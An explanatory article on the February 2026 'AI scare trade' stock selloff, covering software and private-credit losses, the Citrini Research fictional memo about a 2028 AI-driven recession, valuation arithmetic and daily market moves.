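# The February 2026 "AI scare trade" selloff after the Citrini Research note

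## What was the "AI scare trade" and how did it start?

The "AI scare trade" was the selling, in early 2026, of shares in companies that investors thought artificial intelligence could harm. People mostly remember it for one week in late February, but the selling had begun about three weeks earlier. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a little-known analyst firm, and its co-author Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028 in which successful AI destroys white-collar jobs and then the economy. On Monday, US software, IT, payment and private-equity shares fell sharply, and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell again on Thursday and Friday. Those later falls had largely different causes, although the usual account treats the whole week as a reaction to the note. Software shares ended the week about 1% higher.

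### Subscriptions, seats and agents

Most business software is now sold by subscription. Under software as a service (SaaS), the vendor runs the program on remote servers, and the customer's staff use it over the internet. The customer pays monthly or yearly, often at a set price per user, or "seat". A company with 1,000 salespeople on its customer database pays for 1,000 seats. Since most customers renew, a vendor can predict much of its income at the start of each year, and investors paid high prices for this recurring revenue. But per-seat pricing ties the vendor's income to how many people its customers employ. If the company with 1,000 salespeople comes to need only 800, the vendor loses a fifth of its income from that customer, however good its product is. Analysts call this seat compression.

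An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. The agent at the centre of these events was Claude Cowork, which the AI company Anthropic released in January 2026. *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, explains that a user gives Claude, the company's AI model, access to a folder and sets a task. Claude then makes a plan and works through it, for instance turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Agents of this kind could do work that seat-holders used to do, so customers would need fewer seats. Customers could also use agents to write their own replacements for the software they rent, or AI companies could sell the finished work directly, bypassing software vendors.

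Investors usually follow US software shares through the iShares Expanded Tech-Software fund (ticker IGV), an exchange-traded fund (ETF), meaning a basket of shares that trades like a single share. The threat also reached private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds instead of banks. Many of those loans went to software companies, and a lender gains nothing extra if the borrower thrives but loses money if it fails. Some lenders had worried early. Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* reported on 3 February that Apollo had nearly halved the software exposure of its direct lending funds during 2025, from about 20%. Two other lenders, Arcmont and Hayfin, had hired consultants to look for vulnerable companies in their portfolios.

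### Why a distant threat lowers today's price

Little of this damage had yet appeared in the vendors' accounts. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, pointed out that Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the leading vendors, had neither missed their earnings numbers nor told investors that AI was costing them customers. Shares can fall anyway, because a share's value rests on all the cash the company will ever produce, and most of that cash is years away. The simplest formula assumes that cash flow grows at one constant rate for ever:

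value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for holding the share, and it has to exceed the growth rate. For example, a hypothetical share might have $5 of cash flow next year and a discount rate of 10%. If investors expect growth of 6%, the share is worth 5 / (0.10 − 0.06) = $125. If they come to expect 5%, it is worth 5 / (0.10 − 0.05) = $100. Lowering expected long-run growth by one percentage point lowers the share's value by a fifth, even though next year's cash flow is still $5.

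Most of the share's value comes from cash expected more than five years from now. At 6% growth, the first five years supply only about $21 of the $125, and later years supply the other $104. A good quarter, or a customer contract with three years to run, therefore affects only a small part of the price. A drop in expected growth also lowers the price more when expected growth is high. Going from 6% to 5% cuts the value by 20%, while going from 2% to 1% cuts it by 11%, from $62.50 to $55.56. Uncertainty alone can lower the price as much as a worse forecast. If investors still expect 6% growth but now demand a return of 11%, the $125 share again drops to $100.

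In The Star's *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026), Manish Kabra, a strategist at Societe Generale, said investors were questioning whether software earnings would keep compounding. Thomas Shipp of LPL Financial told Bloomberg that the range of growth outcomes had widened, which made it harder to determine a fair price.

### The plugins and the software rout

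Software shares were falling well before the event usually blamed for the selloff. The S&P North American software index lost 15% in January, its worst month since October 2008. Bloomberg attributed the drop partly to the release of Cowork and partly to company results. Microsoft fell 10% on 29 January after slower growth in its cloud sales drew attention to its AI spending, and reports from ServiceNow and the German vendor SAP gave investors more reason for caution. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, described a longer slowdown, in which SaaS growth rates fell from about 30% in 2021–2022 to a low in early 2025 and then barely recovered, as IT departments put their extra money into AI. Ahmed and Krauskopf, in *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets*, calculated that software had trailed the S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points over three months.

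Anthropic added plugins to Cowork on Friday 30 January. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) defines a plugin as a collection of prompts, datasets and scripts that customizes Claude's behavior. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists 11 of them, free to use and alter, for sales, finance, marketing, customer support and other work. The legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) dates the legal plugin to 2 February, but Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) reported its launch on 30 January.

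The heavy selling came on Tuesday 3 February. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 16%, the British information company RELX 14%, the London Stock Exchange Group nearly 13% and the index provider MSCI about 7%. The S&P 500 software and services index lost nearly 4%. The companies that fell furthest sell information and analysis, where a tool that reads documents competes most directly. Jackson Ader, a KeyBanc analyst whom Ford and Reinicke quote, explained that the selling spread further because AI that takes on legal work today might take on sales, marketing or finance tomorrow.

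Firms that lend to or own software companies fell too. On the same Tuesday, the private-equity and private-credit fund managers Apollo, Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl, Carlyle and KKR lost between 3% and 11%. Analysts at Oppenheimer told clients that investors feared credit problems if software weakened. Ford and Reinicke counted more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies that had fallen to distressed prices within four weeks. They also noted falls at the Indian IT firms Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys.

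Several published totals for the losses cover different shares and periods. Kahn's $285 billion is the loss on technology shares in the 24 hours after the legal tool appeared. Reuters' figure of about $830 billion covers the S&P 500 software and services index from 28 January to 4 February. Ford and Reinicke's figure of almost $1 trillion covers the companies in the software ETF over seven days. Both of the larger totals include Microsoft's fall on 29 January, which followed its results and came a day before the plugins, so neither measures the effect of the legal tool alone. JPMorgan's figure was higher still, at $2 trillion. Pringle (2026), in *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*, presents it as a result of the recent selling, while Bove (2026), in *Investor Dan Ives says the tech selloff that has been spooking markets*, reports it as a loss over the past year.

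Part of the fall soon reversed. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), the software ETF lost 15% in eight straight losing sessions to Thursday 5 February, then gained 7.2% in three days. The losing run must have begun on 27 January, and after the rebound the ETF was still about 9% below where it started. By 10 February KKR, Ares, Apollo and Carlyle had won back everything they lost the week before. The S&P 500 software index did worse. It fell 15% between the end of January and 11 February, according to a Reuters report carried by Kitco (2026).

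### Four industries in four days

On Monday 9 February the selling moved to insurance brokers. Before trading began, Insurify, a website that compares car insurance, announced that it had launched an app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The S&P 500 Insurance index then fell 3.9%, its biggest drop since October. *The February 9 Fallacy* (Robinson, 2026) puts the brokers' losses that day at more than $20 billion. The app had been available since 3 February, according to *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026), but there had been no comparable fall before the announcement. It was also an odd rival for the big listed brokers, since it finds car insurance for private drivers and they mostly arrange complicated cover for businesses. Cindy Chen, an analyst at CreditSights, made that point to S&P Global (Ross, 2026), and Insurify's co-chief executive, Giorgos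 Zacharia, said the market had possibly overreacted. The wider S&P 500 rose 0.5% that day and the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed at a record, according to *Stock Shock*, Divine's account for actuaries.

Wealth managers' shares followed on Tuesday, when Altruist, a start-up that serves independent financial advisers, announced a tax-planning tool. According to Altruist's *Hazel can now transform complex returns into personalized tax insights in minutes* (2026), the tool reads a client's tax forms, pay stubs and account statements and helps the adviser produce a personal tax strategy within minutes. Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence explained in ThinkAdvisor that investors feared competition would turn the time advisers saved into lower fees for clients, and that some firms would lose business to others. Rick Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, disagreed, arguing in Bloomberg's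 *Charles Schwab CEO Says AI Is Poised to Boost Wealth Managers* (2026) that Schwab's size made it a natural winner from AI.

Property-services stocks fell on Wednesday with no new product to explain the drop. *Real estate services stocks sink in latest ‘AI scare trade’* (Freund and Bonilla Ramos) quotes the Barclays analyst Brendan Lynch, who found the fall excessive given how little news there was. Lynch accepted that AI might reduce employment and therefore demand for offices, but said this risk was no different from the day before. Investors were selling any business that charges high fees for labour-intensive work. The worry about emptier offices would also explain why office owners' shares fell, as reported in Bisnow's *AI Scare Trade Wipes Out Billions From Commercial Real Estate Stocks*. On Thursday CBRE, the main competitor of the company whose shares fell most, reported a quarterly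 profit of $818 million, up 15% from a year earlier.

The selloff spread to trucking stocks on Thursday 12 February, triggered by an announcement from Algorhythm Holdings. The company had sold karaoke machines as The Singing Machine Company until it rebranded in 2024. Its stock-market value was about $6 million, and its latest reported quarterly sales were less than $2 million. It announced that its freight platform, SemiCab, was helping customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without a matching increase in staff. SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* reports that the Russell 3000 Trucking Index slid 6.6%, and that at one point CH Robinson, which matches shippers with truckers, was down by a record 24%. Ariel Rosa, an analyst at Citigroup, doubted that Algorhythm would disrupt the industry but thought it quite probable that someone would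 try.

| Date | Industry | Falls by the close | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Insurance brokers | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Arthur J. Gallagher 9.9%, Aon 9.3% | Hughes |
| 10 February | Wealth managers | Raymond James 8.8%, LPL Financial 8.3%, Charles Schwab 7.4% | ThinkAdvisor |
| 11 February | Property services | Cushman & Wakefield 14%, CBRE 12%, Jones Lang LaSalle 12% | Freund and Bonilla Ramos |
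| 12 February | Trucking and logistics | Landstar 16%, CH Robinson 15%, Kuehne + Nagel 13%, DSV 11% | SupplyChainBrain |

(Divine gives the figures for Gallagher and Aon the other way round.)

The whole market also fell that Thursday. The S&P 500 lost 1.6% to close at 6,832.76, and the Nasdaq composite lost 2%. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) singles out AppLovin, an advertising-software company whose shares dropped 19.7% even though its profit had beaten forecasts. Fear of displacement does not explain all the losses. Cisco, which makes network equipment, lost 12.3% after it hinted at thinner profit margins. Analysts suspected the margins were being squeezed by the rising price of computer memory, which the AI building boom was pushing up. Gold, silver and cryptocurrencies also fell steeply.

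The phrase "AI scare trade" goes back at least to 11 February, when Freund and Bonilla Ramos credited it to Jade Rahmani, who covers property companies at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods. Two days later, Axios' *The AI scare trade accelerates* (2026) applied it to industries ranging from trucking to software. The software selloff already had its own nickname, "SaaSpocalypse". Jeffrey Favuzza of the Jefferies trading desk used it in Bloomberg's report of 3 February, and his words "we call it" suggest that the desk was already saying it. These reports don't establish who coined either name. In *The SaaSacre of 2026*, nextbigteng (2026) recalls writing about an earlier "SaaSacre" in 2022, caused mostly by rising interest rates.

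### Was the selling overdone?

Many people thought at the time that the selloff was overdone. Their best evidence was that customers weren't leaving. Paul Wick, chief investment officer at Seligman Investments, told Struta that there was no real sign of corporations replacing their big software vendors with AI-written programs of their own. JPMorgan's analysts, in a note that Bove describes, added that changing vendors is expensive and that many customers have multiyear contracts. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, called the selling too broad, and Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities saw a once-in-a-generation chance to buy Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft.

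These are good arguments against a sudden collapse, but they are weaker against the fear that moved prices, which was about growth many years out. A long contract protects the next few years of cash, and the first five years supplied only about a sixth of the value of the illustrative share above. Talley Leger, a strategist at The Wealth Consulting Group, did address the long run. He asked in Reuters' report whether better AI tools shouldn't make software cheaper to produce and so raise software companies' margins. They might, but a vendor's competitors and customers can buy the same tools.

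Others thought earlier prices had been too optimistic. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, in a note reported by Pringle, that as recently as October investors had priced shares as if almost every technology company would succeed. If that is right, a sensible correction would involve a large fall. Michael O'Rourke of Jonestrading told Ford and Reinicke that the selloff was not an overreaction, because after two years of talk about AI changing the world, investors were now seeing signs of it in practice. The pattern of losses among software companies gives this view some support. Tunguz (2026) found that shares of software companies with revenue growth above 20% had risen since the start of the year while those of slower-growing companies had fallen, which is hard to reconcile with blind panic. Tunguz also recalled February 2016, when LinkedIn lost 43% and Tableau 49% in one session after weak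 forecasts or slowing sales, and the selloff reversed within weeks. In 2026, unlike in 2016, there was doubt about whether businesses would keep buying such software.

The case that investors overreacted is much stronger outside software, and Reid also thought the damage to "old economy" companies was overdone. A six-day-old car-insurance app and a press release from a former karaoke company gave investors almost no information about the future profits of Aon or CH Robinson. Investors' behavior had changed. *Wall Street's new trade is dumping stocks in AI's crosshairs*, by Reinicke and Torrence, describes them giving up on picking AI's winners and trying instead to avoid owning any company at the slightest risk. Barclays summarized the in a note to clients as "Sell first, think later," according to Quartz. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson pointed to momentum, since a falling price gives other people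 a reason to sell.

A different worry about AI, easily confused with the scare trade, was also pulling prices down in the same weeks. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, and their shareholders had begun to doubt that the companies would earn the money back. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*, put the loss in the four companies' combined value at nearly $1.5 trillion. AI could upend whole industries and still fail to pay, although Julia Wang of Nomura said it could not do both. If AI companies compete hard enough with one another, cheap AI may ruin the older firms' business and still earn its builders very little, because customers would keep the gain.

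Even so, the broad market had hardly moved. E*TRADE (2026) calculated that the S&P 500 stayed within a range of roughly 4% in the 12 weeks to Friday 20 February. That day, the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's sweeping tariffs, and the index rose 0.7% to 6,909.51, about 1% above its close on the day of the trucking selloff (WTOP, 2026). Cybersecurity shares fell the same day, after Anthropic announced a tool that scans code for security flaws.

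## What did the Citrini note say?

By 20 February, investors had sold shares in one industry after another, usually because a new product threatened that industry alone. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI works as well as its makers hope and ruins many industries at once. The damage then spreads to workers, lenders, homeowners and the government.

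### Who wrote it, and in what form

In *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes Citrini Research founder James van Geelen as a former Los Angeles paramedic with degrees in biology and psychology. He has run the firm since 2023, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Citrini's newsletter costs $999 a year, and The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* calls the note a blog post rather than an analyst's report.

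The idea came from Alap Shah, the founder and chief investment officer of LOTUS Technology Management. Hidden Forces' *Why History Can't Prepare Us for What's Coming* describes LOTUS as a long-short equity fund, which bets on some shares rising and others falling. Shah had earlier co-founded Sentieo, a financial search company, and Das (2026), in *Meet Alap Shah*, adds that he is also chief executive of Littlebird, which makes an AI agent. In the preface, Citrini explains that Shah posed the question, that he and the firm worked out the answer together, and that the firm wrote the note. Shah wrote the other two parts of the three-part series, the last of which is a set of policy proposals for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

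Shah asked what would happen if the optimists about AI kept being right and that was bad for investors. Citrini Research calls the answer "a scenario, not a prediction". The stated aim is to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning very bad but unlikely outcomes. An online summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a podcast interview released six days later, puts the scenario's probability at 10–15%. According to the same summary, van Geelen wanted to connect two market movements of early 2026, rising bond prices and falling software and financial-technology shares. Investors tend to buy government bonds when they expect a weaker economy, so one story might explain both.

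After the preface, the note becomes a memo to clients dated 30 June 2028, in which the narrator looks back on two years of crisis. Invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, the Financial Times, Reuters and others appear throughout the story. The companies in the story are real, as are some of the facts about them, such as the 2022 buyout of the software company Zendesk, but their later misfortunes are fictional.

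The memo opens with that morning's unemployment rate, 10.2%, and with the S&P 500 down 38% from its peak in October 2026. Since the index peaks near 8,000, it must now stand just below 5,000. Measured from the real index's close on 20 February, shares in the scenario gain about 16% before they fall to roughly 28% below that level. Between the peak and the memo's date come these readings:

| Date in the scenario | Event |
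|---|---|
| October 2026 | US job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15% fewer than a year earlier |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The US is in recession, after two quarters of shrinking real GDP |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, the most since April 2020 |
| November 2027 | Markets crash and the Federal Reserve holds an emergency meeting |
| First quarter of 2028 | Federal tax receipts run 12% below official projections |

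### Customers find an alternative to their software vendors

The story starts in late 2025, when coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex suddenly improve. A competent developer can now copy the main functions of a medium-sized SaaS product in a few weeks. The copy has gaps, but it is good enough that an executive reviewing a $500,000 renewal asks whether the company could build the software itself. Most companies have already set their 2026 budgets by then, so the effect on vendors appears only at the mid-year reviews.

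Customers can benefit without building anything. The narrator recalls a purchasing manager at a large company whose vendor expected to raise its price by 5%, as it had the year before. The manager mentioned talks with OpenAI about replacing the vendor, and the vendor renewed at a 30% discount. Smaller vendors such as Monday.com, Zapier and Asana fare worse. Vendors also face more competition from one another and from start-ups, because coding agents let all of them copy features quickly.

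Investors in the scenario expect the small vendors to suffer but think the large ones are safe. They change their minds in October 2026, when ServiceNow, whose software automates office procedures, reports that growth in its net new contract value has slowed from 23% to 14%. Growth has slowed partly because customers that cut 15% of their workforce also cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow announces that it will cut 15% of its own staff, and its shares fall 18%.

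ServiceNow then spends the money it saves by cutting staff on more AI. The narrator contrasts this with Kodak and Blockbuster, which resisted a new technology and lost their markets to companies that adopted it. The software companies of 2026 have to adopt AI because their shares are down 40–60% and their boards are demanding a response, so the companies most threatened by AI adopt it fastest. Each company acts sensibly, but their spending pays for better AI, which lets every other company with office staff make the same cuts.

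In the scenario, coding agents also undercut India's IT companies, which sell the work of programmers who earn a fraction of American salaries. An agent costs little more than the electricity it uses, so clients of Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro cancel contracts at a growing rate through 2027. Citrini Research puts India's yearly IT services exports at more than $200 billion and says they pay for the country's deficit in goods trade. As that income disappears, the rupee loses 18% against the dollar in four months. By early 2028 the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that can't meet their foreign payments, has begun "preliminary discussions" with the Indian government. Taiwan and South Korea do very well over the same period because they gain from the building of AI infrastructure.

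### Agents that shop around

Consumers get their own agents in early 2027. A free shopping agent from Qwen, Alibaba's family of Chinese AI models, prompts every major AI assistant to add something similar. These agents run in the background on phones and laptops, comparing prices and canceling unused subscriptions without being asked.

In the note's scenario, AI agents threaten any business that depends on what Citrini Research calls friction, the time and effort it takes to find a better deal. Most people will accept a bad price to avoid more clicks, and the narrator describes the profits from this as "a giant rent-extraction layer on top of human limitations". Rent here means income beyond what a company needs to keep providing a service. Insurers, for example, earn 15–20% of their premiums from customers who renew without checking other offers, until AI agents start checking every year.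 Buyers' real estate agents had charged commissions of 2.5–3%, partly because they knew more about the market than their clients. Once AI has the same listings and sales records, the typical commission in big cities drops below 1%. On a $500,000 house, the commission falls from at least $12,500 to less than $5,000.

Investors had already sold insurance, financial advice and property stocks from 9 to 11 February. The memo applies the same reasoning to food delivery and card payments. In its largest example, DoorDash, coding agents make it cheap to launch a rival delivery app, and dozens of new ones attract drivers by passing on 90–95% of the delivery fee. Customers' agents then compare all the apps for every order, whereas a person would have opened the one on their home screen. Competition for drivers and customers cuts DoorDash's profit margin to almost nothing.

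Card companies suffer because agents look for ways to avoid fees. When a customer pays by card, the shop gives up 2–3% of the price as interchange, most of which goes to the bank that issued the card. Agents instead pay with stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, which cost a fraction of a cent per payment. In April 2027 Mastercard reports that growth in purchases on its cards has slowed from 5.9% to 3.4%, and its shares fall 9% the next day. Visa recovers some of its losses because it is better placed to handle stablecoin payments. American Express does worst because it loses fees and its well-paid customers lose their jobs. Shares of three other card lenders, Synchrony, Capital One and Discover, fall more than 10% over the following weeks.

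### Ghost GDP and the displacement spiral

In the memo, the losses spread beyond a few industries because the people losing their jobs account for so much consumer spending. By its figures, white-collar workers make up half of US employment and account for about three-quarters of discretionary (non-essential) spending. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. Citrini Research therefore estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would lower discretionary spending by 3–4%.

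The narrator describes a friend who earned $180,000 a year as a senior product manager at Salesforce. She lost that job, searched for six months, and now drives for Uber, earning $45,000. Other displaced professionals also take service and gig jobs, and the extra competition lowers pay for people already in those jobs. Little of this shows in the statistics at first, because well-paid workers live on their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. Colleagues who still have jobs also spend less, in case they lose theirs.

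Meanwhile companies produce more than ever, and the early national accounts look excellent. Ghost GDP is the memo's name for output that appears in those accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". If a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota takes over the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, GDP still counts the output. The workers used to receive much of its value as wages, which they spent on rent, restaurants and holidays. The chips don't spend money, and that value now goes to their owners and the AI companies.

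In the note's displacement spiral, AI gets better and cheaper, so companies lay off staff. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces profits at companies that sell to consumers. Those companies then buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs and pays for further improvements in AI.

Citrini Research argues that falling sales don't end the loop, because a company with less money can still spend more on AI by cutting staff. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI spending has quadrupled, while its total spending has dropped from $105 million to $90 million. (Elsewhere in the note, every dollar saved on staff goes into AI, but here only half does.) A company in trouble has more reason to make this exchange, as long as AI costs less than the staff it replaces.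 This is why, in the note's scenario, the chipmaker Nvidia still reports record sales during the recession and the large cloud companies keep spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres.

New kinds of work don't stop the loop in the scenario, because by 2028 AI keeps improving at the tasks that displaced workers would turn to. A programmer can't move into managing AI if AI can already do the managing. The narrator concedes that for two centuries technology has created more jobs than it destroyed, but those new jobs needed people to do them. For example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for another twenty years. AI does create some jobs in the scenario, but dozens of old ones disappear for each new one, and the new ones pay much less.

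The memo describes the spiral as "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". In an ordinary recession caused by building too many houses, construction slows, interest rates fall, and cheaper loans eventually revive construction. In the memo's scenario, the slump happens because AI keeps getting better, and the slump does nothing to reverse that. Cutting interest rates doesn't help much either. Even with rates at zero, a company can still replace a product manager on $180,000 a year with an agent that costs $200 a month, or one seventy-fifth as much. A critic replied, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, that prices are the missing brake.

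The memo uses "negative" in its everyday sense of harmful, but in technical terms the spiral is a positive feedback loop. Gaffney's *Kinds of Positive Feedback in Economics* uses "positive feedback" for movements away from balance that feed on themselves. Negative feedback pushes a system back towards its starting point, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. Gaffney's example is a price that brings supply and demand into line.

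### From software loans to life insurance and mortgages

The real economy is already shrinking when the trouble reaches finance, beginning with private credit. Citrini Research describes a market that grows from under $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion by 2026, with much of the money in loans for buyouts of software companies. The buyers had assumed revenue would grow by around 15% a year indefinitely. Fund managers are slow to admit that it won't. They lower the value of their holdings from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then 85, even though the share prices of similar listed companies imply 50. In April 2027 the rating agency Moody's downgrades $18 billion of debt at 14 software borrowers, and defaults begin a few months later.

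The biggest default in the scenario is at Zendesk, which sells software for handling customer questions and complaints. Two private-equity firms, Hellman & Friedman and Permira, bought it in 2022 for $10.2 billion, with $5 billion of loans from a group led by Blackstone that included Apollo and Blue Owl. The lenders had relied on Zendesk's subscribers continuing to pay. By 2027, AI agents settle most customer problems before anyone needs to open a case, and subscription income shrinks. In September, Zendesk breaks the terms of its loans, which lenders now value at 58 cents on the dollar, a loss of $2.1 billion on the $5 billion they lent.

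At first the lenders say they can absorb such losses. A bank can fail when its depositors all withdraw their money at once, but investors in private-credit funds commit their money for seven to ten years and can't withdraw it in a panic. But some of this "permanent capital" is ordinary people's retirement savings. Apollo, KKR and Brookfield had bought life insurers, which sell annuities that savers pay into now in return for an income later. The insurers then invested the savings in loans that their new owners arranged, and the owners earned money on both the insurance and the loans.

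Insurers can't wait for the loans to recover, because as defaults mount, regulators require them to back private loans with more capital (the owners' own money, which covers losses). The insurers must raise that money or sell loans, and by late 2027 they can do neither on good terms. Many have also passed part of their risk to affiliated companies in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, partly funded by outside investors, so nobody can tell who will bear the losses. After Moody's warns that it may downgrade Apollo's insurer, Athene, Apollo's shares fall 22% in two days. The November crash happens because investors discover that the whole system is "one long daisy chain of correlated bets on white-collar productivity growth".

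Home loans are a much larger bet of the same kind. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, and a lender who grants one for thirty years assumes that the borrower's income will stay roughly the same. Before 2008, lenders gave mortgages to people who couldn't afford them. The borrowers at risk in 2028 in the note's scenario looked excellent when they took out their loans, with deposits of 20%, steady jobs and credit scores of 780 out of 850, but then their incomes fell. Many keep up their payments only by emptying their savings, borrowing on credit cards and giving up everything inessential, which lowers consumer spending further.

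In the memo, house prices by June 2028 have fallen 11% over a year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. Missed payments remain well below their 2008 level, so there is no full mortgage crisis. If one came later in the year, the narrator would expect the fall in shares to approach the 57% drop of the 2008 financial crisis, which would take the S&P 500 to about 3,500.

### The government's response and the return to 2026

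The government could support displaced workers, but it raises most of its money by taxing pay. In the memo's figures, workers' share of GDP fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024. It then drops to 46% by 2028, a larger fall in four years than in the previous fifty. The government therefore collects less in income and payroll taxes just as more people need help. Unemployment benefits, which are meant to support people between jobs, don't suit workers who may never find a comparable job.

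Politicians discuss two remedies. The "Transition Economy Act" would pay displaced workers directly, funded by government borrowing and a tax on the computing power that runs AI. The "Shared AI Prosperity Act" would give the public a share of the income from AI and pay it out to households. Neither has passed by the end of the memo, and demonstrators have blocked the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices for three weeks. Soon after the note came out, Shah himself said in an interview covered by Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) that governments should consider taxing windfall gains from AI to cushion the loss of jobs.

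In the memo's last lines, Citrini Research leaves the fictional scenario and reminds readers that it is February 2026, the S&P 500 is near its record high, and none of the loops has begun. The firm is "certain some of these scenarios won't materialize" but equally certain that AI will keep improving and that human intelligence will command a smaller premium. It tells investors they still have time to work out how much of their portfolios depends on assumptions that won't last the decade. The memo ends with "The canary is still alive," a reference to the birds miners once carried to detect poisonous gas.

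## How did the market move from 23 to 27 February?

US stock exchanges reopened on Monday 23 February, the day after Citrini Research published the note, and the S&P 500 fell 1.0%. By Wednesday evening the index had more than recovered. It then fell on Thursday and Friday and ended the week 0.4% lower, at 6,878.88. The software ETF lost far more on Monday, rose on each of the next three days and finished the week with a gain. Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026), a summary for investors, gives these daily changes:

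| Day | S&P 500 | Dow | Nasdaq | Software ETF | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 23 | −1.0% | −1.7% | −1.1% | −4.7% | The Citrini note, a higher US tariff and new tools from Anthropic |
| Tuesday 24 | +0.8% | +0.8% | +1.0% | +1.9% | Anthropic's partnerships with software firms; AMD's chip deal with Meta |
| Wednesday 25 | +0.8% | +0.6% | +1.3% | +3.1% | Buying ahead of results from Nvidia and Salesforce |
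| Thursday 26 | −0.5% | 0.0% | −1.2% | +2.2% | Nvidia's shares fall after record results; Salesforce's rise |
| Friday 27 | −0.4% | −1.1% | −0.9% | −1.3% | Job cuts at Block, high producer prices, a UK lender's collapse, tension with Iran |
| Whole week | −0.4% | −1.3% | −1.0% | +1.0% | |

### Three falls for the S&P 500, two for software

In *The week when AI changed everything*, Bacon wrote for CNN that fears about AI made the stock market tumble on three days. Bacon describes the falls of Monday and Thursday, and the third must be Friday, the only other day on which the S&P 500 fell. The Nasdaq also fell on those three days, but the Dow gained 17 points on Thursday, and software shares fell only on Monday and Friday. "Tumbled" is also a strong word for the S&P 500's losses of 0.5% on Thursday and 0.4% on Friday. Even Monday's fall was smaller than the index's 1.6% loss on 12 February,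 the day of the trucking selloff.

The weekly figure for software takes a short calculation, because each day's percentage applies to the previous day's closing price. After a loss of 4.7%, $100 in the software ETF is worth $95.30, and it then takes a gain of 4.9% to get back to $100. To find the change over the week, multiply the five daily factors:

0.953 × 1.019 × 1.031 × 1.022 × 0.987 = 1.0099

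The $100 was worth $97.11 on Tuesday evening, $100.12 on Wednesday, $102.32 on Thursday and $100.99 on Friday, a gain of about 1.0%. (Adding the percentages would give 1.2%.) Anyone who bought the ETF just before the note came out had their money back within three trading days. Anyone who had held it since New Year was still down nearly 22%, even after Thursday's rise.

The S&P 500 recovered from Monday's fall just as quickly, closing at 6,946.13 on Wednesday, 36.62 points above its close on the Friday before the note. It then fell 67.25 points over Thursday and Friday, ending the week down 30.63 points. All of the week's net loss therefore came after the index had regained Monday's losses. If the note caused that loss too, investors' fear of it must have faded by Wednesday and returned on Thursday. Plenty of other news on Thursday and Friday explains the later falls more simply.

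### Monday's tariffs and Tuesday's rebound

Investors also had new tariffs to react to on Monday. President Trump had answered Friday's Supreme Court ruling with a temporary 10% tariff on imports, then raised it to 15% on Saturday. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, put the tariffs ahead of the fear of AI in explaining the day's fall. Financial shares in the S&P 500 fell 3.3% and shares of companies that make everyday consumer goods rose 1.5%, as investors moved into companies whose sales hold up in bad times. The Dow fell further than the S&P 500 partly because it weights its 30 members by share price, and two of its more expensive shares, IBM and American Express, were among the day's biggest losers.

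Software shares recovered on Tuesday after Anthropic streamed a presentation on AI agents for large companies and announced new tools for human resources, engineering and investment banking. Three weeks earlier, its release of a set of Cowork plugins had come just before the heaviest day of software selling, but this time Anthropic presented existing software and data companies as partners. Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions* lists new connectors, which let Claude use another company's program or data, for Docusign, LegalZoom, FactSet and MSCI, among others. It also names Salesforce's messaging service Slack, S&P Global and the London Stock Exchange Group. Investors had sold shares in MSCI and the London Stock Exchange Group on 3 February because they thought Claude was likely to hurt those businesses.

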